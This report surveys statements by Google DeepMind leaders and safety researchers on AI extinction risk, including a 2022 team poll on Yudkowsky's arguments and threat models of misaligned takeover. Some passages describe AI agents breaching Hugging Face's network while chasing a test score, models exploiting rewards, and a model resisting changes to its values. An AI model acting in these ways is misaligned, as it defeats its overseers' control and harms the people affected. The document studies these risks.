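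Huang is the strongest counterexample to the claim that fear of extinction is marketing. Nvidia sells the chips that train most large AI models, and its market value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. If the fear were good for sales, few people would have gained more from spreading it, yet he has not done so. The broad version of the claim, that the whole technology industry promotes the fear, is therefore wrong.

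A mission to save humanity from dangerous AI can be more useful to a new laboratory than to an established company. In 2015 OpenAI had to attract idealistic researchers and wealthy donors, and such a mission was a good way to do it. In February of that year, months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to sell at the time, which suggests he meant it, but he may already have been thinking about starting a company.

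His later statements became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention the possibility. There is more than one possible explanation. Someone who had used the fear to raise money might stop mentioning it once investors found it awkward, but so might someone who still believed it and had lawyers advising caution, or someone who had changed his mind. OpenAI's actions have also been inconsistent. In 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing a California AI safety bill, and two years later it called for national rules. A company that wanted regulation only to block its rivals could have done both if it disliked the bill's terms and expected to influence the national rules.

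The charge that people dismiss the risk to protect sales fits the large companies better, and some direct evidence supports it. In *Genius Makers*, a history of modern AI, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg and some of his researchers, including Yann LeCun, tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. But LeCun has defended the same view for years with his own arguments, and Zuckerberg may have been protecting his company from warnings he sincerely thought were nonsense.

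The pattern could also have arisen if the founders and the other executives all believe what they say, because they entered the industry for different reasons. People who thought in 2010 or 2015 that general AI would be the most important invention in history were more likely to start a company to build it, and that belief makes both the hopes and the fears seem larger. People who ran shops, search engines or chip factories came to AI later, as one business among several.

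The evidence is thinner for ordinary researchers. Field's industry participants agreed slightly more than the academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27), as the career explanation predicts. But his averages suggest that only fourteen people from industry answered, and they were less inclined than the academics to say that safety work wastes time, which the career explanation doesn't predict. The safety researchers averaged 1.57, and their careers depend on the risk being real. A career motive explains both ends of the scale equally well, so it doesn't show which end is closer to the truth.

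A speaker's motives affect how much weight a statement deserves. If Huang would call AI harmless whether or not it was, his saying so is no evidence either way. A statement against the speaker's own interests deserves more weight, because fewer people would make it without believing it. But sincere people can still be wrong. The 22 forecasters in the institute's debate had no obvious reason to lie, and their estimates ranged from one in a billion to 65%.

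## What DeepMind's founders and executives have said

Shane Legg gave a numerical estimate of the risk in 2011, in reply to questions from Alexander Kruel, when he had little to gain or lose by doing so. DeepMind was about a year old. Demis Hassabis recalled in a talk at Stanford's business school that the founders had a couple of million dollars at the time and took no salary (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Kruel introduced Legg to readers as a researcher on the theory of superintelligent machines and didn't mention the company. Legg and Hassabis now work for one of the largest companies in the world, which makes their motives for what they say harder to judge.

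### Legg's answers to Kruel

When Kruel asked about extinction from "badly done AI", Legg replied that it depended on the definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that this could take a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

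Legg's range of 5 to 50% assumed that somebody had done the AI badly, so quoting it as his p(doom) would be a mistake. If there was an even chance of that, and well-made AI was safe, the range for human-level AI in general would be 2.5 to 25%. The one-year limit lowers the estimate, because it excludes any catastrophe that takes longer. The estimate also covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes. Legg chose two numbers far apart to show how little he knew, not to give a low forecast and a high one.

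His ranking of the danger is easier to interpret, and it shows that he accepted the risk, whatever probability he would have settled on. Asked whether AI outweighed other threats to human survival, he called it "my number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted knowing little about pathogens.

He expected the people who had built a human-level system to scale it up, so he didn't rely on the machine making itself superhuman overnight. He thought it would probably start improving itself once they had scaled it up. This could go very fast or prove impossible, since extra computing power might add less and less intelligence.

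Legg thought that the world needed to spend much more on reducing the risk, but that the main obstacle was cultural, because the subject would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. He also wrote that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Companies are now racing each other, but they are doing so openly and seem to be driven at least as much by the hope of profit as by panic.

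Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build general AI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody knew how a human-level system would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". One reader objected that people can check which of a set of possible designs are safe without building any of them. Legg's point was stronger in 2011 than it is now, because researchers today can at least experiment on the systems they are worried about.

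He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of 2011 he repeated the forecast and also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. When the eight years were up, there were learned versions of each ability, but no single system had them all. A later commenter on the blog thought that Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, came surprisingly close. Being about three years late is a good result for a forecast that most of the field would have laughed at, but the forecast was about AI's capabilities, and no comparable test can show whether he was right about extinction.

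### Job applicants, a signature and a more hopeful number

Legg made a habit of raising the dangers of general AI with job applicants, and Lila Ibrahim, then DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME in 2023 that conversations with him had led her to worry about her children's future. Legg said he wanted to see how comfortable people were thinking about things beyond the current state of the art. An applicant could pass that test by discussing extinction calmly and concluding that it wouldn't happen, so the interviews may have favored people who took general AI seriously, whether or not they feared it.

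In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Ibrahim signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The sentence is unusually clear about the outcome because it names extinction rather than "harm" or "disruption". It gives no probability or date, doesn't say whether the danger comes from AI that escapes control or from people who misuse it, and doesn't commit anyone to a policy. People could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% and want a larger research budget or put it at 50% and want a ban. But a signatory can't consistently call the risk nil or unworthy of attention, so Hassabis and Ibrahim, who both signed, can't be counted as dismissing it, at least as of 2023.

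That same year Legg was fairly hopeful. He led DeepMind's team working to prevent a catastrophe from AI with harmful goals, and told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve this problem by 2028. "It may not be as hard as we think," he said. He argued that researchers had dealt with many of the difficulties people foresaw early on, such as getting AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists hadn't changed their minds in response. A pessimist could reply that a system may understand human values without acting on them.

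Legg still gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Taken together, his two estimates imply something he didn't spell out. If they were independent, the chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2028 with the problem still unsolved would be:

0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

They are probably not independent. Fast progress towards general AI leaves less time to solve the problem, although more capable AI may also help to solve it. The 15% is the chance that developers will have to choose whether to release a system they can't make safe. The chance of extinction is lower, because they might hold the system back, or release it and be lucky. But a 15% chance of facing that choice within five years is a good reason for concern, even using the numbers of someone who thought the problem "doable".

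### Hassabis at Stanford

In May 2026 Hassabis closed a Google event by saying that people would one day look back and realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". On 22 May, in an interview at Stanford with the university's president, Jonathan Levin, he explained that by the singularity he meant the era that begins around the arrival of general AI, which he expected in about 2030, give or take a year. When Levin said he had heard that Google's press team might not have liked the line, Hassabis said that society needed to hear it because there wasn't long to prepare.

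Levin then asked about the many Americans who dislike AI. "I think the public's right to be concerned," Hassabis answered, and said he too was concerned about several aspects of the technology. Most of what followed was about economic change, who would share in the benefits, and what would give people's lives meaning. He described the technology's safety as one part of the problem. The closest he came to discussing extinction was when he said of the heads of the AI companies, "Nobody wants something catastrophic to go wrong."

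He thought that safety suffers because the companies are in a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two of them could each release a model now or test it for another three months. If both wait, neither loses ground and the world is safer. But each does better by releasing now whatever its rival does, because it can gain customers if the rival waits and loses less ground if the rival releases. So both release early, although both might prefer that both wait. Hassabis said that this had to change urgently and that some form of government involvement was part of the answer.

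He also thought some of his peers were "way too certain" in public, and wondered whether there were "ulterior motives" behind some of their messages, such as raising money. He didn't say whom he meant, or whether they were exaggerating AI's dangers or its benefits. Still, his remarks suggest that some of the people whom outsiders accuse of marketing suspect their peers of it too.

The Stanford Daily's article on the talk, *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), quotes Hassabis as saying that this transition leaves humanity with "little margin for error". Neither phrase is in the transcript that McDowell published. The transcript is automated and lightly edited, so it may leave out something the student reporter heard, but the wording is too uncertain to use as evidence that Hassabis fears for the species.

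### The July essay

Hassabis had told Levin that he would probably set out his ideas on regulation later in the year, and he did so on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He sorted the dangers roughly by when he expected them. AI models already posed a challenge for cybersecurity, and nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge". Further off, people would need safeguards to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". Most of the near-term dangers are forms of misuse, and the one that looks most like the classic argument that AI could cause extinction comes last. He didn't say what would happen if people lost control, and he didn't use the word "extinction" or give a probability.

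This reticence annoyed some readers. The blogger thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that Hassabis "won't name what the downside risks actually are" and that an uninformed reader might think he was worried about jobs. That is a little unfair, since Hassabis named bioweapons and loss of control, but he didn't spell out the consequences. He signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, and three years later, when he thought general AI was much closer, he described the same danger in words that would frighten only people who already knew what they meant.

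thezvi also quotes Nate Soares, who was glad that Hassabis admitted that experts disagree but annoyed that he passed over what they disagree about. According to Soares, the question is whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. This is a selective summary too, since many of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance below 5%. But Hassabis could have told his readers that the disagreement runs from almost nothing to more likely than not, and it would have helped them to understand why he wanted new institutions.

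His optimism in the essay was also conditional. He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space", and he wrote that the field and society weren't currently doing that. If both statements are true, his confidence doesn't apply to the present course of events. Aaron Scher, another critic whom thezvi quotes, called the optimism "a vibe, not a trustworthy basis for predictions". Hassabis based it partly on his faith in human ingenuity. At Stanford he had put this more strongly, saying that humanity has always figured things out when the chips were down, but that would be true of humanity right up until a danger destroyed it.

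He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safety measures, and signs of deception. The scheme would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

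Eli Tyre, also quoted by thezvi, asked whether a company would be exempt if it never released a model and used it only to build more powerful ones. This is a serious gap because Hassabis worried about losing control of systems that improve themselves, and a company can run those in its own data centres for months without selling anything.

In an interview Axios published the day the essay appeared, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis was more specific about timing. He called current AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months, openly available models that no government controlled could pose the same risks, along with much graver biological and nuclear ones. He stressed that danger would also come from the companies' own more powerful models. The interview came out two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack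 on its systems, so he wasn't reacting to public news of it, though people now often connect "warning shots" with that attack.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

Hassabis signed the July essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a job he gave up three weeks later. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

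Google DeepMind has a head but no chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported independently that Hassabis was giving up the title and that Kavukcuoglu would not take it. *Featured authors*, a list on Google's blog, gives Hassabis's titles as chair and chief scientist. Some later articles still call him the chief executive, perhaps partly because he still runs Isomorphic.

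Hassabis told staff that he was handing over day-to-day operations to concentrate on the big picture and help influence what was coming. Nolan described the company as under strain. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its original launch target, and several senior researchers had left, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and went to Anthropic. These problems were the background to the change, but they may not have caused it.

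Hassabis ran DeepMind until 5 August and has been an influential adviser since. For anyone collecting the company's views on extinction, the date of that change matters more than the reason for it, because any warning he has given since then has not come from the person in charge. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini, and Hassabis's statements are poor evidence of what Kavukcuoglu thinks.

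### "It's not zero"

The day after the announcement, Fortune published an interview with Ibrahim, who had become Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*, asked how likely she thought extinction was. "It's not zero," Ibrahim said. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She said she answered this way because she is an engineer.

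This is almost useless as an estimate, because it rules out only a probability of zero and is compatible with both one in a billion and nine in ten. She also said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", and that during earlier waves of technology, such as social media, companies hadn't discussed the risks properly when they made investment decisions. The two questions that keep her up at night are whether the company is doing everything it can to reduce the risks and whether it is doing everything it can to realise the benefits. These remarks and her signature in 2023 show that she accepts the risk, though she doesn't claim to know its size.

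Ibrahim's reason for refusing to give a number is respectable, and Legg gave much the same reason in 2011, but he also said how wide his uncertainty was. A government given a range of 5 to 50% can see that the danger would justify great effort even at the low end, while one told only that the risk is "not zero" has to guess. Ibrahim was equally unwilling to predict good outcomes. When Royle raised Elon Musk's forecast that money won't matter by 2036, she answered that nobody can really say what the future looks like. So her vagueness wasn't limited to questions where a clear answer might embarrass Google.

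### Answering Amodei

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Hassabis replied on X the next day that the essay "points towards the right path forward", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He added that the details needed work but the direction was correct "for meeting this critical moment", and he mentioned his own proposal for a standards body.

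Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared what the heads of four AI companies had endorsed and found that all four wanted to slow down but each proposed something different. Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis did not commit DeepMind to this, and instead proposed inspectors based outside the company, under government oversight. This is arguably the stronger design, since inspectors whom a company hires may hesitate to embarrass it. But Anthropic could start on its plan at once, while his had to wait for the US government. He also no longer ran DeepMind, so he may not have been in a position to promise anything.

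Legg was less enthusiastic about Amodei's idea, calling it "interesting directionally" and "worth considering" in a Financial Times interview, which CNA summarised on 16 September in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He warned that AI's abilities must not get ahead of the means of controlling them. Asked about timing, he said he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. In 2011 he had given the same odds of human-level AI by that year. If "minimal" AGI is a lower bar than human-level AI, he has become slightly less optimistic about the pace of progress, or slightly more careful with his words.

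A fuller account, ifeng's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), reports that Legg disagreed with executives at OpenAI and Nvidia who had announced that general AI was already here. He doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg was interviewed for the launch of the DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google. The institute is meant to widen public discussion of general AI. One of its first essays, by DeepMind's Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticised Astra's transparency.

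Legg's two messages are consistent, because someone who thinks general AI hasn't arrived can still think that safety work is falling behind, and he had expected the date of its arrival to be close for more than two decades. But his 70% estimate for solving the safety problem by 2028 dates from 2023, and anyone who quotes it as his present view should mention that.

### Dublin, a profile and a post

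In October 2026 Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots". According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he said that today's systems weren't powerful enough to do major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up. He asked companies and governments to put more effort into security.

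In a Mint profile published the same month, he said of AI's future, "It's not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana". He said he was "updating nearer and nearer" and now expected general AI within two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier in 2026. He also said he was "in the solutions business" and thought that people who see a problem but have no solution should probably work harder. This attitude suits an engineer, and it may explain why he so seldom describes the worst outcome. But it would be a poor rule for deciding what to warn people about, because some of the dangers most worth mentioning are ones nobody yet knows how to prevent.

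On 1 December Hassabis reposted a warning from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that humanity may be approaching a point at which AI systems improve themselves with little or no human instruction. Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) reports that Hassabis called the regulation and governance of AI "very important". The article, which wrongly calls him chief executive, attributes nearly identical sentences about human oversight and changing safety standards to both men, so it is hard to tell how much of this Hassabis said himself.

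Hassabis emphasized different dangers during 2026. He talked about security failures in Dublin, mostly about misuse in the Axios interview, and largely about economic upheaval at Stanford. Loss of control appears in the July essay and in the post he shared in December. Reading only one of these statements could give a misleading view of what worries him. His signature in 2023 is still the clearest evidence that he takes the risk of extinction seriously.

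### What they gain or lose by speaking

In 2011 Legg's opinions drew ridicule. By his own account, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in the field, thought he was "pretty crazy" for expecting human-level AI so soon. His audience on LessWrong was friendlier, and his reputation may even have helped DeepMind, then a young company, hire people who believed in general AI. Still, it is hard to see a commercial reason for him to tell strangers that the product he hoped to build might have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

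Senior managers at a listed company now have good reason not to give a probability, because a number is easy to quote and hard to take back, as Legg's was. Hassabis and Ibrahim's silence about probabilities therefore doesn't show that they think the risk is small, since silence would be equally natural in someone who privately put it at 1% or 30%.

Some warnings also carry little risk for a Google executive because they point out a competitor's failures. OpenAI's agents carried out the most prominent of the hacks that Hassabis described in Dublin, and Legg disputed OpenAI's claim to have reached general AI. Both men may well be right, but Hassabis's statement to Axios that danger would come from the leading companies' own future models deserves more weight, because those include Google's Gemini.

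A suspicious reader could also see self-interest here. A company whose flagship model is late gains if its rivals agree to slow down, and the rules Hassabis proposed would give the companies they covered what he called significant prestige. Self-interest might explain part of the timing, but it explains less about the belief, since Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for restraint in the same weeks, and Legg was worrying about an arms race fifteen years earlier, when DeepMind had no products to protect.

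In July, Hassabis wrote publicly that companies were "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and needed more time. In his August note to staff, he wrote that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, and that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here" and he firmly believed it would. Pichai's accompanying message said the company had to "continue to move fast". Google published both messages the same day, so neither man was speaking in confidence. Someone in a prisoners' dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still try to win as long as the others don't. We can't tell from Hassabis's speeches what he would choose if caution meant that Google fell behind, and since August the choice has no longer been mainly his.

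## What DeepMind's safety researchers have written

Hassabis and Ibrahim have avoided saying how likely extinction is or how it would happen, but DeepMind's safety researchers have written about both. Their most revealing document is a poll from August 2022. Eight members of the alignment team, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, went through one of the bleakest arguments about AI and recorded where they thought it was wrong.

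### Yudkowsky's list and the people who marked it

The argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *AGI Ruin*, published the same year, gave 43 numbered reasons for thinking that general AI would kill everyone. He was asking for much less than perfect safety, but wrote that with the techniques people had, even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" was too much to ask.

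Yudkowsky begins the list with strategy. He argues that AI will not stop at the human level, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could overpower humanity if it had even a modest channel for influencing the world. In his view, people will get one chance to align such a system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again, and they can't simply agree not to build it. He concludes that somebody would have to carry out a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and that only an AI capable of killing everyone could do it. He then argues that training would fail to make that AI safe, and finally that the people working on the problem aren't up to it.

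Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the team, ran the poll. Respondents rated each argument on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and could add comments. She published no names and sorted the ratings for each argument from most to least favourable, so nobody can follow one person's answers down the list. The team then picked out the arguments that had drawn the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most controversy. Counted by section, they were:

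| Part of the list | Arguments | Most agreement | Most controversial | Most disagreement | Not singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic challenges | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving from safe training to dangerous use | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Giving a system the right goals | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading what a system is thinking | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Other schemes that won't work | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
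| Failings of the field and of society | 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 43 | 9 | 16 | 4 | 14 |

Some of the most alarming premises were among the nine that drew the most agreement. The team largely accepted that AI would pass the human level and that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. One respondent remarked that the words "sufficiently high", which Yudkowsky used to describe the system's abilities, were "doing a lot of the work". Another doubted Yudkowsky's route to takeover, but thought a system that only gave written advice could probably take over if enough people tended to defer to it and nobody was being careful. The team also agreed that some problems will first appear in situations that are already dangerous, and that a system reasoning about how to reach a goal has no natural tendency to let people correct it.

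They disagreed about whether the danger could be avoided. Of the four who commented on the claim that humanity can't just decide not to build general AI, three were unsure and one mostly disagreed. One of the three who were unsure thought that cooperation between Western companies was feasible and might provide enough time. Five commented on Yudkowsky's claim that weaker, specialised AI would be too limited to end the danger, and two agreed while three didn't. Three of five commenters agreed, at least mostly, that there was no general method for checking a system's inner goals, but the other two hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would supply one.

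The need for a pivotal act was one of the four arguments the team rejected most. They accepted that the period of acute danger has to end, but most didn't think a small group had to end it with one dramatic move. One respondent wanted people to use general AI to explain the risks, improve regulation and speed up alignment research. The same respondent, who worked for a company whose founders set out to build general AI, thought that a tiny group wanted to build a "tremendously ambitious (and thus also dangerous)" AI and that most of the world would rather it didn't.

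A reader objected that explaining the risks helps only if it eventually stops everyone with a computer from building a dangerous system. This is a serious problem for the gradual approach, although it is less pressing for now because frontier models need so much computing power. Rohin Shah, another member of the team, replied to a different reader that he and his colleagues didn't expect to reduce the risk to zero. They thought strategies without a pivotal act would reduce it more than strategies with one.

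The team also rejected the claims that a world likely to survive would already have a plan and that researchers must be able to discover the dangers for themselves. One person wrote that the second claim "seems wild" because no existing field of research works that way.

### What eight anonymous answers can show

The agreement can make the respondents seem more pessimistic than they were. Yudkowsky argued that discovering that a moderately capable AI was planning to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a more capable one that wasn't. All four people who commented on this mostly agreed, but each added that the discovery would still be useful or that the same tools could keep the dangerous system from arising. Krakovna acknowledges in her write-up that people often accepted a statement but not what it implied about the danger, and that she should have asked for two ratings.

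The comments don't reliably show how people voted either. Two people commented on the claim that no output a human could check would be powerful enough to save the world, and both disagreed with it. The team still listed the claim as controversial, so others must have agreed without explaining why.

Because Krakovna sorted the ratings, the poll also can't show whether anyone found the whole case convincing. If four people accepted one argument and four accepted another, they may be the same four or four different people. Nobody gave a probability of extinction. The eight respondents were volunteers who had already chosen to work on AI safety, and none of them were building models or products. Around that time, a member of the team counted some 20 to 25 full-time staff on DeepMind's two alignment teams, so about a third of them answered.

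The poll is still better evidence than a set of percentages would have been. The respondents had all read the strongest pessimistic case, and their comments show that they understood it and had particular objections, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. About a year later, Krakovna thought the pattern probably still held for the team, or had moved somewhat towards disagreement, though she hadn't repeated the poll. The language models of the time seemed to her "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for their abilities, meaning they didn't pursue outcomes as single-mindedly as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

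### How a misaligned system would get that far

The team spent the rest of 2022 working out what it was afraid of. Krakovna listed the results, under her screen name, in Vika's *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). Several of the posts deal with a scenario called the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares had described. Krakovna told an interviewer that members of the team were interpreting it differently, so they divided it into three claims:

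1. An AI system's abilities improve in a sudden jump, so that it no longer resembles its earlier versions.
2. The methods that kept the earlier versions aligned stop working.
3. People fail to intervene, because they don't notice the jump coming or can't agree to stop.

This makes the scenario easier to argue with. A person who expects gradual progress can reject the first claim and still worry about slower ways of losing control. Someone who expects a jump can hope that the methods will still work after it, or that earlier failures will have taught people to stop in time. Soares's account also relied on an analogy with human evolution, and Krakovna complained that it didn't explain what would happen inside a machine-learning system.

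She did accept one of the ideas behind it. The internet contains few plans for disempowering humanity that would work, so a system would have to go beyond what people had written. But AI has done this before, as in 2016, when DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human expert would have expected. Krakovna thought it would be hard to remove a system's ability to invent unwelcome things while keeping the inventiveness people want for curing cancer.

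In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna explains which parts of the case for existential risk from AI she finds convincing. She put the chance that AI causes extinction within fifteen years at around 10%, and she was most worried about misaligned systems that seek power. The page is undated, but it refers to Google DeepMind, so it was written after the merger in April 2023.

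She was most confident about the beginning of that story. Systems certainly exploit badly written rewards, as the tomato-watering agent did with its bucket, and she counted more than 70 examples. She thought there was weaker evidence that systems learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, because experiments had shown only how the systems behaved, not what goals they had learned. One of her main uncertainties was whether language models pursue goals at all, since a collection of learned habits can look much the same from outside. The evidence on power-seeking was "quite uncertain". The nearest thing to a current example was flattery, and she doubted that models flattered people on purpose. She was presumably speaking before the attack on Hugging Face, which would have been a stronger example.

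She doubts the same step most as Thorstad does, but her estimate is much higher than most sceptics'. She based about 60% of her view on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples. Her 10% estimate is more pessimistic than the 10% median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, because hers covers only extinction and only the next fifteen years.

### Shah: plausible, but not what he expects

Rohin Shah now leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of general AI. In a 2023 interview with Robert Wiblin on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that machine-learning researchers were "fairly allergic" to conceptual arguments and that he partly sympathised. Theories of how neural networks work have often failed to predict what the networks do, and an argument that seems sound may have objections that nobody has thought of yet.

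He did find some of these arguments persuasive, including that a system trained with a correct reward may not end up pursuing it. But he didn't think anyone had a compelling case that AI built by machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default.

Shah also described his colleagues' opinions, though he warned that DeepMind was too big for him to have a good picture of them. He said some people had come to do interesting machine learning and hadn't thought much about general AI, but by 2023 it felt much closer to them and they had become more receptive to arguments about risk. He favoured slowing AI down everywhere if someone could enforce it, and said many colleagues agreed, including some who didn't work on existential risk. This is one of the few reports about what the rest of DeepMind's staff think, but Shah presumably hears most from people interested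 in his work.

He was less sure about the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Safety researchers learn most from the most capable models. If chips and algorithms kept improving and budgets kept growing during the pause, companies might catch up as soon as it ended. Dangerous systems would then arrive no later than they would have without the pause, and researchers would have had less time with the models just before them. This argument applies to a short pause on training, but not to a slowdown that also covered chips and research.

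Shah and Wiblin recorded a second interview on 4 December 2025. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah still thought a catastrophe from misalignment was plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but he had heard no argument that made him expect one. He emphasised that these opinions were his alone.

Shah's main argument in 2025 was that a system trained on short tasks should learn to get reward quickly and has no obvious reason to acquire an ambition that would take years to fulfil. Without such an ambition, it would have much less use for power. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score and changes in whatever way would have raised the score, and companies were scoring attempts that lasted a week at most. Shah had also examined well-known cases of models lying and scheming, and most didn't look to him like a competent system pursuing a large goal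 of its own. In one Anthropic experiment, a model tried to keep its trainers from changing its values. Shah replied that the trainers had arguably taught it to hold on to those values.

The attack on Hugging Face seven months later fits Shah's prediction surprisingly well. The agents' apparent focus on how the test was scored is roughly what one would expect of systems that have learned to pursue a high score. But Shah had offered the prediction as reassurance, and this short-term aim was enough to lead the agents into a real company's network. A system evidently doesn't need a goal lasting years to do some of the things people fear from systems with such goals.

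Shah is also optimistic because he expects people to see most of the problems coming. He expects progress to stay fairly smooth for a given amount of computing power and labour. Even if AI systems take over AI research, he thinks the first of them will be expensive and inefficient, so the resulting explosion should take years rather than months. Researchers can already practise supervising systems that know more than they do. Shah conceded that some risk would remain when systems first become able to take over, because methods that had worked until then might fail. Wiblin pressed him on this, arguing that success with today's models is little evidence of success with superhuman ones.

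Shah doesn't think good methods are enough, either. In 2023 he thought it quite plausible that a company would build a dangerous system with an inferior safety technique when the right experts could have told it about a better and cheaper one. By 2025 he was more worried about government. He thought AI that speeds up AI development should also speed up safety research, since the two kinds of work are so similar, but he doubted that it would do the same for regulation, or that officials would want to use it that way.

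#### A solvable problem and a one-in-ten chance of extinction

Alexander Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind when he gave a talk on AI risk at his college reunion in 2025. In his notes, he makes an argument much like the four steps at the start of this report, and then gives his "gut feeling" that humanity faces at least a 10% chance of extinction from general AI. His answer to whether humanity was doomed was "Maybe, but probably not. But maybe." His estimate was close to Krakovna's, and Neel Nanda has since given the same minimum. The similarity may not be very significant, because 10% is a convenient figure for a risk that someone takes very seriously but doesn't expect to happen.

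Turner also wrote that he didn't think getting an AI to prioritise the intended goals was a hard computer science problem. One reader was shocked that someone in his job would dismiss the difficulty when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on the problem for two decades and failed. A reply blamed the failure on the institute's own mistaken assumptions. Another commenter said that existing methods didn't meet two requirements: they had to keep working once a system was capable enough to get round human control, and they had to work in situations very different from its training, such as running a large part of the economy.

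Those are the right objections, but Turner had made a similar point himself. He told his audience that nobody could know whether today's techniques would work on a superintelligence until one existed, when it might be too late to correct a mistake. He also worried that competition was pushing safety aside and that totalitarian governments would use whatever AI they could get. So someone can think the technical problem is manageable and still fear extinction because he doubts that people will manage it. By 2026 Turner had raised his estimate to one in three.

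### The safety paper of April 2025

DeepMind's long paper on the safety of general AI, which Shah led, is much more guarded than any of these personal statements. Its authors, who find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, divide the risks into four categories, as described by Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*:

- misuse, when people deliberately use AI to do harm
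- misalignment, when a system does harm that its developers didn't intend
- mistakes, when faults in design or training cause unexpected failures
- structural risks, which come from conflicting incentives among people, companies, countries or AI systems.

Nolan's article opens by reporting that, according to the paper, human-level AI could arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity". The quoted words come from a passage in the paper about which harms count as severe. The researchers give the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear example, leave less extreme cases for society to judge, and add that general AI could pose a risk of severe harm. They give no probability of extinction and, as Nolan notes, don't say specifically how it would happen. By publishing the paper, DeepMind showed it was willing to name extinction as a possible outcome of its own line of work, but it did not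 predict that outcome.

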